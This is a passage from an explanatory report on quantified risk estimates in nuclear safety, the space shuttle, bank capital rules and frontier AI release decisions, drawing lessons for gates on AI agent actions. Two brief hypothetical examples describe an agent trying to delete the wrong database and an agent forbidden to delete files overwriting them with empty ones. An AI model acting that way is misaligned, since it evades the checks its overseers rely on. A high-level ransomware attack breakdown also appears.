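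The NRC was slow to give risk estimates a formal role again. In 1995 it decided that staff should use probabilistic assessment more, but only to complement the traditional layers of protection. It issued its first guidance on using the results to change a plant's requirements in 1998, 23 years after the study.

### Two estimates for the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

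The range safety officer had based his estimate on a record of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early failures of new designs lowered the rate to about 1 in 50, and special care with parts and inspection might have lowered it below 1 in 100. NASA officials disputed the reference class because these rockets had carried no people. Their objection was reasonable, since engineers take more care with crewed flights, but NASA had no comparable record to support a figure a thousand times lower.

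The closest Feynman comes to quoting a derivation is a sentence from a NASA safety analysis, which argued that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The same analysis contrasted "numerical probability usage" with the "engineering judgment" NASA used for crewed flights. In Physics Today (1988), Feynman suggested that NASA had exaggerated how cheap the shuttle would be and how often it could fly to win money from Congress, and that its leaders then preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties. He called this only a theory, and many people he discussed it with disagreed.

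Feynman also asked three engineers and a manager to write down the probability that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, then said he was 100% confident, then settled on 1 in 100,000. But other engineers disagreed with one another. The engine's manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

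By 2003 NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. The chance of at least two losses was 31% if the true risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 1 in 1.6 million if it was 1 in 100,000.

On flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets, but a count of successful flights did not include these warnings. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody fully understood the seals. A gate's log can mislead in the same way if it records only whether an action did harm. An agent that tried to delete the wrong database and failed only because it lacked permission would count as a success.

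The definition of failure also changed. Aviation rules treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure, but after cracks turned up in the shuttle's engines, the reviewers counted only a blade that broke completely. No engine had ever failed under that definition. This is one reason to write down what counts as harm before looking at the record.

### Whether anyone can check the estimates

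In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) looked for evidence that quantified safety assessments are accurate. A direct test is seldom possible because it would take far too long, as it would for software that must almost never fail.

Rae and colleagues therefore asked whether different analysts get similar answers, since a method that produces very different answers to the same question can't be accurate. In several benchmark exercises, teams received the same data about a plant and estimated the probability of the same event, such as a gas release that kills civilians. Their estimates often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by as much as a million. Rae and colleagues concluded that such assessments are not accurate enough to compare with a safety target.

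The teams could choose their own methods, so analysts who follow a common standard might agree more closely. But the margins in real decisions can be small. In one NRC assessment of five reactors, the estimated risk of an early death was one-tenth of the target at two of them. An error of a factor of 1,000 would far exceed that margin. A company can run the same experiment on its own gate by giving two teams the same logs and comparing the priors they produce.

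Rae and colleagues also sorted flaws from the literature and peer reviews into levels. At the lowest level, nobody can reconstruct how the analyst got the answer. An assessment that fails to describe its source material belongs there, so ARF's undocumented priors would have this flaw. At the next level, the errors outweigh the uncertainty that the assessment is supposed to measure. Examples include obviously contrived results, such as a risk that exactly meets its target, and leaving out human error. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, similarly objected in 2000 that risk assessments of nuclear plants assumed far fewer mistakes by workers than experience showed.

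False assumptions of independence appear only at the third level, where flaws may distort the result but are unlikely to dominate it. That seems too lenient for a system that depends on backups, since in the pump example the assumption changed the answer by up to a factor of 1,000. Rae and colleagues call their scheme a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Even so, they believe a good assessment probably helps people design safer systems. They found no evidence that it helps more than cheaper methods without numbers, but they think those methods share many of the same flaws.

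### Scores and colours instead of probabilities

Organisations that distrust precise probabilities often use a risk matrix, a grid that sorts hazards into bands for likelihood and severity and gives each cell a rating. A typical one might look like this:

| Annual probability | Loss under $10,000 | Loss of $10,000 to $1 million | Loss over $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
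| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose one hazard has a 9% chance of causing a $900,000 loss, and another has an 11% chance of causing a $20,000 loss. The matrix rates the first medium and the second high, even though the first has an expected loss of $81,000, about 37 times the second's $2,200. This happens because both losses fall in the same wide band, while the small difference in probability crosses a boundary.

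Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that ranking hazards in the wrong order is a general weakness of risk matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard misranks two environmental hazards. Cox also found that matrices can do worse than chance when more likely hazards tend to be less severe, as is common with accidents.

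Suppose a risk matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5. Hazards in the lower half of both scales get a low rating, and those in the upper half of only one get a medium rating. If the two values always add up to 0.75, a hazard with 0.4 and 0.35 gets a low rating and has a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.14, while one with 0.7 and 0.05 gets a medium rating and has a risk of 0.035. Every hazard with a medium rating has a risk below 0.125 and every hazard with a low rating has a risk of at least 0.125, so picking at random would be better than using the matrix.

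Multiplying scores has a similar problem. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail. They commonly score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. A failure with scores of 8, 3 and 4 gets 96, and one with scores of 5, 5 and 4 gets 100, so the second has priority. But these scales are ordinal, meaning the numbers only rank failures. If each step in frequency stands for a tenfold increase, the second failure is 100 times as frequent as the first, but its frequency score is only 1.7 times as high. If the scale's designers had given the first failure's severity a 9 instead of an 8, its product would be 108 and it would have priority, even though the failures themselves would be the same.

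The remedy is to use real quantities instead of ordinal scores. A loss in dollars multiplied by its probability is an expected loss, even if both numbers are rough, while "severity 4 times likelihood 3" has no comparable meaning.

### Confidence in safety arguments

Safety engineers also need to know how much to trust the argument that a system is safe, which they cannot learn from failure rates. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) examined twelve proposals for calculating that trust. They tried to reproduce each proposal's own example, then changed its inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

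One proposal, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each statement depends on the statements linked to it. In its example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated its hazards. That argument is only as good as the list of hazards. Graydon and Holloway kept everything else fixed and changed the confidence that the list was complete:

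| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
| --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

The three results lie on a straight line. Each percentage point of confidence in the hazard list adds only 0.036 points to confidence in safety, and the network would still return 86.4% with no confidence in the list. An assessor who required 85% would therefore accept the system even if everyone agreed that the engineers had missed some hazards. Changing one input at a time would have been enough to find this problem, though that method often misses others.

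In a second proposal, by Ayoub and colleagues, strong evidence about some hazards can hide weak evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway built an argument about 21 hazards and undermined the evidence for one of them, lowering its score from 0.8 to 0.05. The overall score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the quality of the evidence, the overall score dropped to 0.08. Whether the system passed therefore depended on how finely the hazards were divided.

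A third proposal, SERENE, summarises the frequency of a system's failures separately from their severity. Graydon and Holloway compared two systems with four kinds of failure each. The expected loss was about 1 for the system whose worst failure was among the rarest, and about 1 million for the system whose worst failure was the most common, yet the method gave both the same result. A gate that multiplies the average probability of several harms by their average loss would have the same flaw.

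A method that fails in extreme cases can still be useful in ordinary ones, but showing this takes evidence. Only two of the twelve proposals came with any empirical assessment. One was an experiment with 31 master's students, and the other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway don't dispute the underlying probability theory, but they object to using it to decide whether a critical system enters service until someone has shown that the results are trustworthy.

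### What judgement without numbers misses

Apostolakis, an MIT professor who has worked on nuclear risk assessment, defends the method without claiming that its totals are accurate. In his view, anyone who declares a plant safe has already made a judgement about probabilities, and leaving out the numbers makes that judgement harder to examine and does not remove the uncertainty.

His best evidence comes from comparing the two approaches on the same systems. Before WASH-1400, nuclear experts believed that severe core damage was extremely improbable and would always be catastrophic. WASH-1400 found that it was much more likely than they had thought but often less harmful. It also found that radioactive material could bypass the containment building by a path the traditional analysis had missed.

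Engineers used failure modes and effects analysis to identify 313 scenarios for the shuttle's auxiliary power units and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. In a later quantified assessment, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of those were not on the list. At a chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah, analysts found during construction that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock. The operators added a vent and limited how long anything could stay inside.

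The shuttle also shows that avoiding numbers does not prevent overconfidence. NASA's management preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities and still believed the risk was 1 in 100,000. An early quantified assessment put the risk of losing the vehicle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 per flight, with 90% confidence. Over 113 flights, that range implies 0.5 to 1.5 losses, compared with the two that occurred.

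These examples come from an advocate, and none is a controlled comparison. A second team might have found the missing scenarios by looking again, without calculating anything. The examples support using numbers to search for weaknesses and decide which to fix first. They give much less support to approving something because its calculated risk is below a limit, and Apostolakis does not recommend that. He wants independent experts to review every assessment and decisions to be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", so that the numbers add to the traditional safety requirements without replacing them. The NRC likewise combines probabilities with engineering judgement.

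Apostolakis also lists what the assessments of his time handled badly or not at all, including operators' mistakes during an accident, poor safety culture and failures of digital software. He praises analysts for not assigning failure rates to software on dubious assumptions, and prefers to rely on extensive testing and diverse software systems. Designers of an AI gate have to estimate failure rates for software far harder to analyse than any he had in mind. If they follow his advice, they will keep safeguards that do not depend on the estimate, however low the calculated risk.

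## What finance learned from risk models

Engineers seldom see enough accidents to check their risk estimates, but a bank's traders make a profit or a loss every day. Since the 1990s, regulators have used this daily record to test banks' risk models and to require banks whose models fail to hold more capital. The test is good at catching models that misjudge fairly common losses, but the losses that ruin banks are much rarer.

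### Value at risk and the losses beyond it

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a small share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk at 99% is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. A bank can calculate this by applying the market movements of the last 1,000 days to today's portfolio and finding the loss that only the ten worst days exceed. Many banks instead assume a normal distribution (a bell curve), for which the 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations.

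The measure leaves out how bad the worst days are, so two very different portfolios can have the same value at risk:

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at risk at 99% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Losses on the ten worst days in 1,000 | $12 million each | $12 million on nine days, $500 million on one |
| Average loss on those ten days | $12 million | $60.8 million |

The last row shows the expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. The Basel Committee, the international body that sets capital standards for banks, has since replaced value at risk in its capital formula with expected shortfall, averaged over the worst 2.5% of cases. For a normal distribution, that average is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the old measure. The change therefore matters mainly for portfolios like B, whose extreme losses are larger than a normal distribution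 implies.

Value at risk can also miss a danger completely. Suppose a contract earns a small fee on most days but has a 0.6% chance of losing $100 million. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because the loss occurs on fewer than one day in a hundred. Two independent contracts like this have a 1.2% chance of at least one such loss, so their combined value at risk is $100 million. By contrast, the expected shortfall of even a single contract is about $60 million.

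Some AI gates use the same two measures. The gate for stored information described earlier limits value at risk by allowing at most a 5% probability of exceeding its loss limit. ARF's optional setting averages the worst 5% of failure rates, which is expected shortfall applied to failure rates instead of losses.

### The multiplier of three

In 1996 the Basel Committee agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they needed for market risk. But a bank had to multiply its ten-day value at risk by at least three.

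GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* gives several reasons for the multiplier of three. It provides a cushion against events too rare to model, such as market breaks. Some banks already used the square root of time to scale short-term estimates up to a year, which multiplies a ten-day estimate by five. Comparisons with banks' actual trading results suggested that three was enough, and the banks' stress tests also influenced the decision. These are good reasons for a multiplier well above one, but they don't establish that it should be three.

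Gerhard Stahl published a derivation in 1997, after the Committee had adopted the number. He started from Chebyshev's inequality, which states that for any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of landing more than k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². If the distribution is symmetric, at most half of that probability is on the loss side. Setting it to 1% gives

1 / (2k²) = 0.01, so k = 7.07

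A bank that assumes a normal distribution uses 2.33 instead of 7.07, which is about three times as large. So if the bank has the right standard deviation but the wrong shape, its true value at risk is at most about three times its estimate. As *A remark concerning value-at-risk* points out, the normal distribution's light tails can still cause banks to underestimate value at risk significantly.

But the result depends on the other assumptions. Without symmetry, a one-sided version of the inequality gives a factor of 4.3. With symmetry and a single peak, the factor is 2.0. Someone who wanted to justify a multiplier of two or four could have found a theorem for either, so a derivation found after the number was chosen is much weaker support than one used to choose it.

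### What 250 days can show

The Committee also tied the multiplier to a check on outcomes. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its one-day 99% value at risk, over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model should have 2.5 on average. The table gives the multiplier for each result, and the probability of that result for models that cover 99%, 98% and 97% of days:

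| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model (99%) | 98% coverage | 97% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also failing many good ones. In the yellow zone, the capital requirement goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic.

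The Basel Committee derived the multiplier increases partly by calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and for a normal distribution the 99% value at risk is about 1.14 times the 98% one. Multiplying the original multiplier of three by 1.14 gives roughly 3.4. The Committee also considered that real losses have fatter tails than a normal distribution. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now starts the multiplier at 1.5 and raises it to at most 2.0, with the same zones and the same maximum increase of one third.

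The backtest is good at detecting a model that is badly wrong about moderately rare losses. A model that covers only 95% of days has a 0.5% chance of reaching the green zone. But a model that covers 98% of days, which has twice as many exceptions as it should, has a 44% chance.

Because the test counts exceptions without measuring their size, portfolio B's loss of $500 million would count the same as a loss of $12 million. The Committee tells supervisors to worry more about large exceptions, but their size doesn't affect the count. The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, but a sudden change in market conditions can produce ten in a few weeks, all for the same reason.

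The test also doesn't show whether three was the right number to start from, because it checks the model's one-day estimate and the multiplier applies to the ten-day one. To check the multiplier, supervisors would have to see how often losses exceed a bank's whole capital requirement, which should almost never happen. There is a similar gap with expected shortfall. It now determines banks' capital under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, but banks still backtest value at risk.

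The test works only because a 99% limit should produce a few exceptions a year. A bank would wait about 40 years to see a loss expected once in 10,000 trading days. Counting the harmful actions an AI gate approved could test the gate in the same way, but only for fairly common harms.

Several of the detailed rules would suit an action gate. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its exception count by losing data. Banks must document and explain every exception. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year must calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula set by regulators instead of its own model.

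The Committee is also strict about parameters that banks set by judgement rather than estimate. In its examples of the evidence supervisors may ask for, a bank must describe how it chose such parameters, explain why it can't estimate them, and show that the choice does not understate risk. Even then, the Committee generally doesn't regard the risk as one the bank can model. ARF's decay constant of 0.05 would not meet this standard because no reason is given for it. Strictly speaking, the Committee's own multiplier of three would not meet it either, although the Committee chose a number that makes banks hold more capital.

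### What a bank gains by understating risk

Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998), in *The Cost of Conservatism*, argued that the rules might give banks an incentive to underestimate value at risk as much as possible. The backtest is supposed to prevent this, and the 1996 tables can be used to calculate how well it does. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million, its results follow a normal distribution, and supervisors always apply the increases:

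| Reported value at risk | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Average multiplier | Average capital required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 2.5 | 3.05 | $305 million |
| $88 million | 5 | 3.32 | $293 million |
| $81 million | 7.5 | 3.63 | $294 million |
| $71 million | 12.5 | 3.94 | $279 million |
| $50 million | 31 | 4.00 | $200 million |

When a bank moderately understates its risk, the penalty nearly cancels the gain. But the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions, so a bank that halves its risk estimate needs a third less capital than one that reports honestly. The supervisor's power to withdraw permission to use the model deters banks from doing this. A gate with automatic penalties for bad estimates would need a similar last resort, such as sending every action to a person for review.

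### Mortgage ratings and an assumed correlation

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. The top layer's risk therefore depends on whether defaults happen together.

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and that each loan has a 30% chance of default in a slump and a 2.2% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the top layer now loses money about 10% of the time. Assuming that the defaults are independent is the same mistake as treating a plant's backup pumps as independent.

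Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating, AAA, to the top layers of many collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built from mortgage bonds. Standard & Poor's put the chance that a AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). About 28% defaulted, according to the agency's later figures, which is more than 200 times the predicted rate. The official *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that Moody's, another agency, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

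Moody's partly hand-set the correlations between mortgage-backed securities. Gary Witt, a former manager there, told the inquiry that the agency had no good model for them and "made them up" by asking analysts how related they thought the securities were. Asking experts was not unreasonable, since the data they used included no nationwide fall in house prices. But this was far from a structured elicitation, and the issuers paying for the ratings wanted them to be high.

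Besides misjudging correlation, the agencies expected too few mortgages to default. The top layers would have been safer if their default estimate had been right.

### A spreadsheet at JPMorgan

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives and had exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, and its value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). This put the office well within its limit without it having sold anything. The traders then enlarged the portfolio, which eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

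The *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) found that staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. One spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk.

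The office had argued that its old model overstated the risk, and it may have believed this. But the office would also benefit from a lower number, and it had developed the new model itself. A separate group reviewed the model before approving it, but the task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had rushed the reviewers and may have made them more willing to overlook flaws in how the model ran. In May the bank returned to the old model and raised its published first-quarter average from $67 million to $129 million.

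The ratings and the JPMorgan model involved the same incentive. When a parameter determines whether someone may do something profitable, that person has a reason to push the parameter in the convenient direction. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to look harder for errors that hurt them than for errors that help them, so a mistake like the one in the spreadsheet is likely to survive. A team whose launch depends on a gate would have the same reason to question a high prior and accept a low one.

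### Models that agree until a crisis

Letting a bank choose between respectable risk models can be risky if the models disagree. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James, Valenzuela and colleagues, 2016) compared the highest and lowest risk forecasts that widely used methods gave for the same data. The methods mostly agreed in calm periods but disagreed much more in crises.

One reason is that models differ in how quickly they discount old data. One model might weight the last 1,000 days equally, while another gives each day 6% less weight than the day after it. As long as volatility is constant, the two produce identical estimates, so even years of comparing them would not reveal the difference. If volatility then triples for 20 days, the first model's estimate rises by 8% and the second's by 158%, which makes the second estimate 2.4 times the first.

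The choice of model therefore matters most when the stakes are highest. A developer could face the same problem after running two classifiers on the same routine agent actions, finding that they almost always agree, and keeping the cheaper one. Their agreement on routine actions is only weak evidence of how they would compare during an attack.

### Simple rules

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) that regulators should respond to this kind of uncertainty with simpler rules. In their sample of about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, a plain leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without adjusting for risk, distinguished the banks that later failed better than the official risk-weighted ratio did. A complex rule has many parameters to estimate from few crises, and each one gives banks another way to lower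 their requirements.

Critics reply that banks game simple rules too. If $100 billion of government bonds and $100 billion of risky mortgages require the same capital, a bank can earn more by holding the mortgages. Banks can also make their assets look smaller. According to the report by Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, Lehman used a transaction called Repo 105 to remove about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008, which lowered its reported leverage. An AI agent forbidden to delete files could similarly overwrite them with empty ones.

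Basel III, the banking standards that followed the financial crisis, uses both a risk-weighted capital ratio and an unweighted leverage ratio. That seems sensible, since a trick that improves one often leaves the other unchanged or makes it worse. The equivalent for a gate would be a loss formula combined with a few fixed prohibitions.

Some banks are giving up their own models for market risk. The latest Basel rules let them choose between the regulators' standard formula and their own models, which have to pass tests for each trading desk. Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that UBS and the Bank of Montreal, which are already under these rules, chose the formula. Regulators are considering easier tests, but risk managers expected only a small increase in the use of banks' own models, according to *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past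 glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026).

The timetable is also uncertain. The European Commission has delayed its version by three years to see what the US and Britain do, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). The US proposal had no deadline when Bautzer and Wilkes wrote *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026).

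### Supervisory guidance on model risk

The main American guidance on managing models in banks was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

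The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing to get the faults corrected. JPMorgan's reviewers may have lacked some of that standing. Banks should normally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank can't wait, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

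Under the regulators' guidance, validators should assess and document the model's design, including its assumptions and qualitative judgements. They should also compare its outputs with what happened, which the regulators call outcomes analysis. The regulators note that when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, this comparison is useful for evaluating that judgement. An elicited prior is a form of expert judgement.

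The guidance also describes an inventory of all the models a bank uses or is developing, with enough information to understand their risks separately and together. If five gates use the same prior, for example, an error in it affects all five, and separate reviews of the gates could miss this. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may not see the code or the data, but the regulators still consider it sound practice to understand the model's design and monitor its results. They also want the bank to justify any changes it makes to the vendor's settings.

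The guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing to cover. That leaves bankers to settle many questions about these systems on their own, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A gate that calculates a failure rate with a Beta distribution might still count as a traditional statistical model, even if the agent it controls is outside the guidance.

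When the new guidance came out, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for OCC examiners that does cover generative and agentic systems. The title follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence, not only for systems more capable than people.

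In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls, human oversight and independent validation should increase with the consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology is. An agent that follows simple rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). An examiner can ask a bank where its gate's loss ratio came from, but neither the framework nor the April guidance requires the bank to have a basis for it.

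## Risk estimates used in releasing frontier models

Most developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at the limit of current capability) base release decisions on what a model can do. They rarely state a probability of harm, because they have no long record to test one against. They release only a few models a year, and the harms they fear most have never happened. A bank, by contrast, can test its risk model every trading day.

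### Capability thresholds

In a safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, tests new models for them, and commits to extra safeguards if it finds one, such as tighter security around the model's files or filters that block certain requests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyberattack thresholds of eight developers. In the versions examined, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". OpenAI's higher level covered a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's was "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, where uplift is what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. Google DeepMind also referred to additional expected harm, but gave no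 figure.

None of the eight thresholds includes a numerical probability. An outsider can calculate a loss ratio from "block above 1%", but not from "sufficient uplift".

A few developers have used other numbers. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. In 2023 OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but later dropped the figure. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition covers only severity, so a developer could adopt it and still disagree with xAI about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event is acceptable.

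Thresholds also depend on what a developer compares the new model with. Many frameworks use existing AI systems as the baseline, which Jackson and colleagues think could gradually normalise intolerable risks. If each of five releases raises the risk by 20% over the one before, each increase looks modest, but the risk ends up 149% above the original baseline.

Koessler and colleagues argue for setting limits on risk itself, because harm is what people want to avoid and a capability is only one of its causes. But capabilities are easier to measure. They therefore recommend that a developer first decide how much risk it will accept, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. The uncertain risk estimate still influences the release decision, but the developer makes that estimate earlier, when there may be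 less pressure to launch.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 requires developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define them. The code accepts qualitative scores and risk matrices as well as probability distributions, so a developer can comply without publishing a probability. Its acceptance criteria are normally based on measurable tiers of capability, to which developers may add risk estimates.

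### From a ransomware attack to an annual loss

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to calculate the missing numbers. Its method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, starts with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. It then calculates the annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

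*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, organised criminals break into a small business through a flaw in an internet-facing application, steal its data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. For attackers without useful AI, SaferAI's best estimates are:

| Step | Chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded |
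| --- | --- |
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

With ten criminal groups, 200 attacks per group and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the annual loss is

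10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million

To include AI's effect, SaferAI represents the scenario as a Bayesian network in which the attack steps and the other factors can depend on the AI's benchmark scores. The scores come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. SaferAI ranks the tasks by difficulty and asks experts to estimate each factor for an AI that could solve every task up to a given one. To limit the work, it leaves out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

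Experts give a best guess and a range for each factor, and SaferAI fits a Beta-family distribution to each answer. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a distribution of losses.

### Data, experts and simulated experts

The numbers in the ransomware scenario come from several kinds of source:

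| Number | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Ransom and repair costs without AI | Industry surveys, adjusted by the researchers |
| Success rates of attack steps without AI | The researchers' judgement, informed by security reports and checked by an expert |
| What the AI can do | Benchmark results |
| Effect of AI on this scenario | Nine human experts and, separately, five simulated ones |
| Effect of AI on the other eight scenarios | Five simulated experts, with one human checking for implausible answers |

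Even the figures based on data involve a lot of judgement. For example, the researchers derived the average ransom of $550,000 from a survey figure of $106,000, which they treated as a median and multiplied by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. A second company's average was also about $550,000, but for businesses of all sizes. The researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay, although one survey suggested that more than half do.

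They also checked the result against a known total. Their ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms, which scales up to about $600 million for all such criminals. Recorded ransom payments in 2024 were $813 million, so the estimate is plausible. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the scenario, and the check can't confirm the individual factors, because twice as many attacks with half the success rate would give the same total.

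The researchers also tested their expert review. They falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, then sent all twelve to a reviewer, who objected to the three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and wrong numbers that the researchers themselves believed might be harder to spot.

The effect of AI is more speculative. No benchmark tests ransom negotiations, so SaferAI uses Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files. SaferAI acknowledges that neither benchmark is ideal for this and that ransom size may have little to do with performance on either.

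### An interval with a factor of 200

For AI at the level of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely annual loss was $103 million, with a 90% interval from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. This figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, whereas the $102 million above is a product of best guesses, so their similarity does not show that AI made no difference.

The most likely loss is the wrong number for a gate because expected loss is an average. SaferAI's table of results does not include the average, but a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the same interval would have an average of about $450 million. With a limit of $200 million, a gate that used the most likely loss would approve a release that a gate using the average would block.

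The intervals for the individual factors show where the uncertainty comes from:

| Factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
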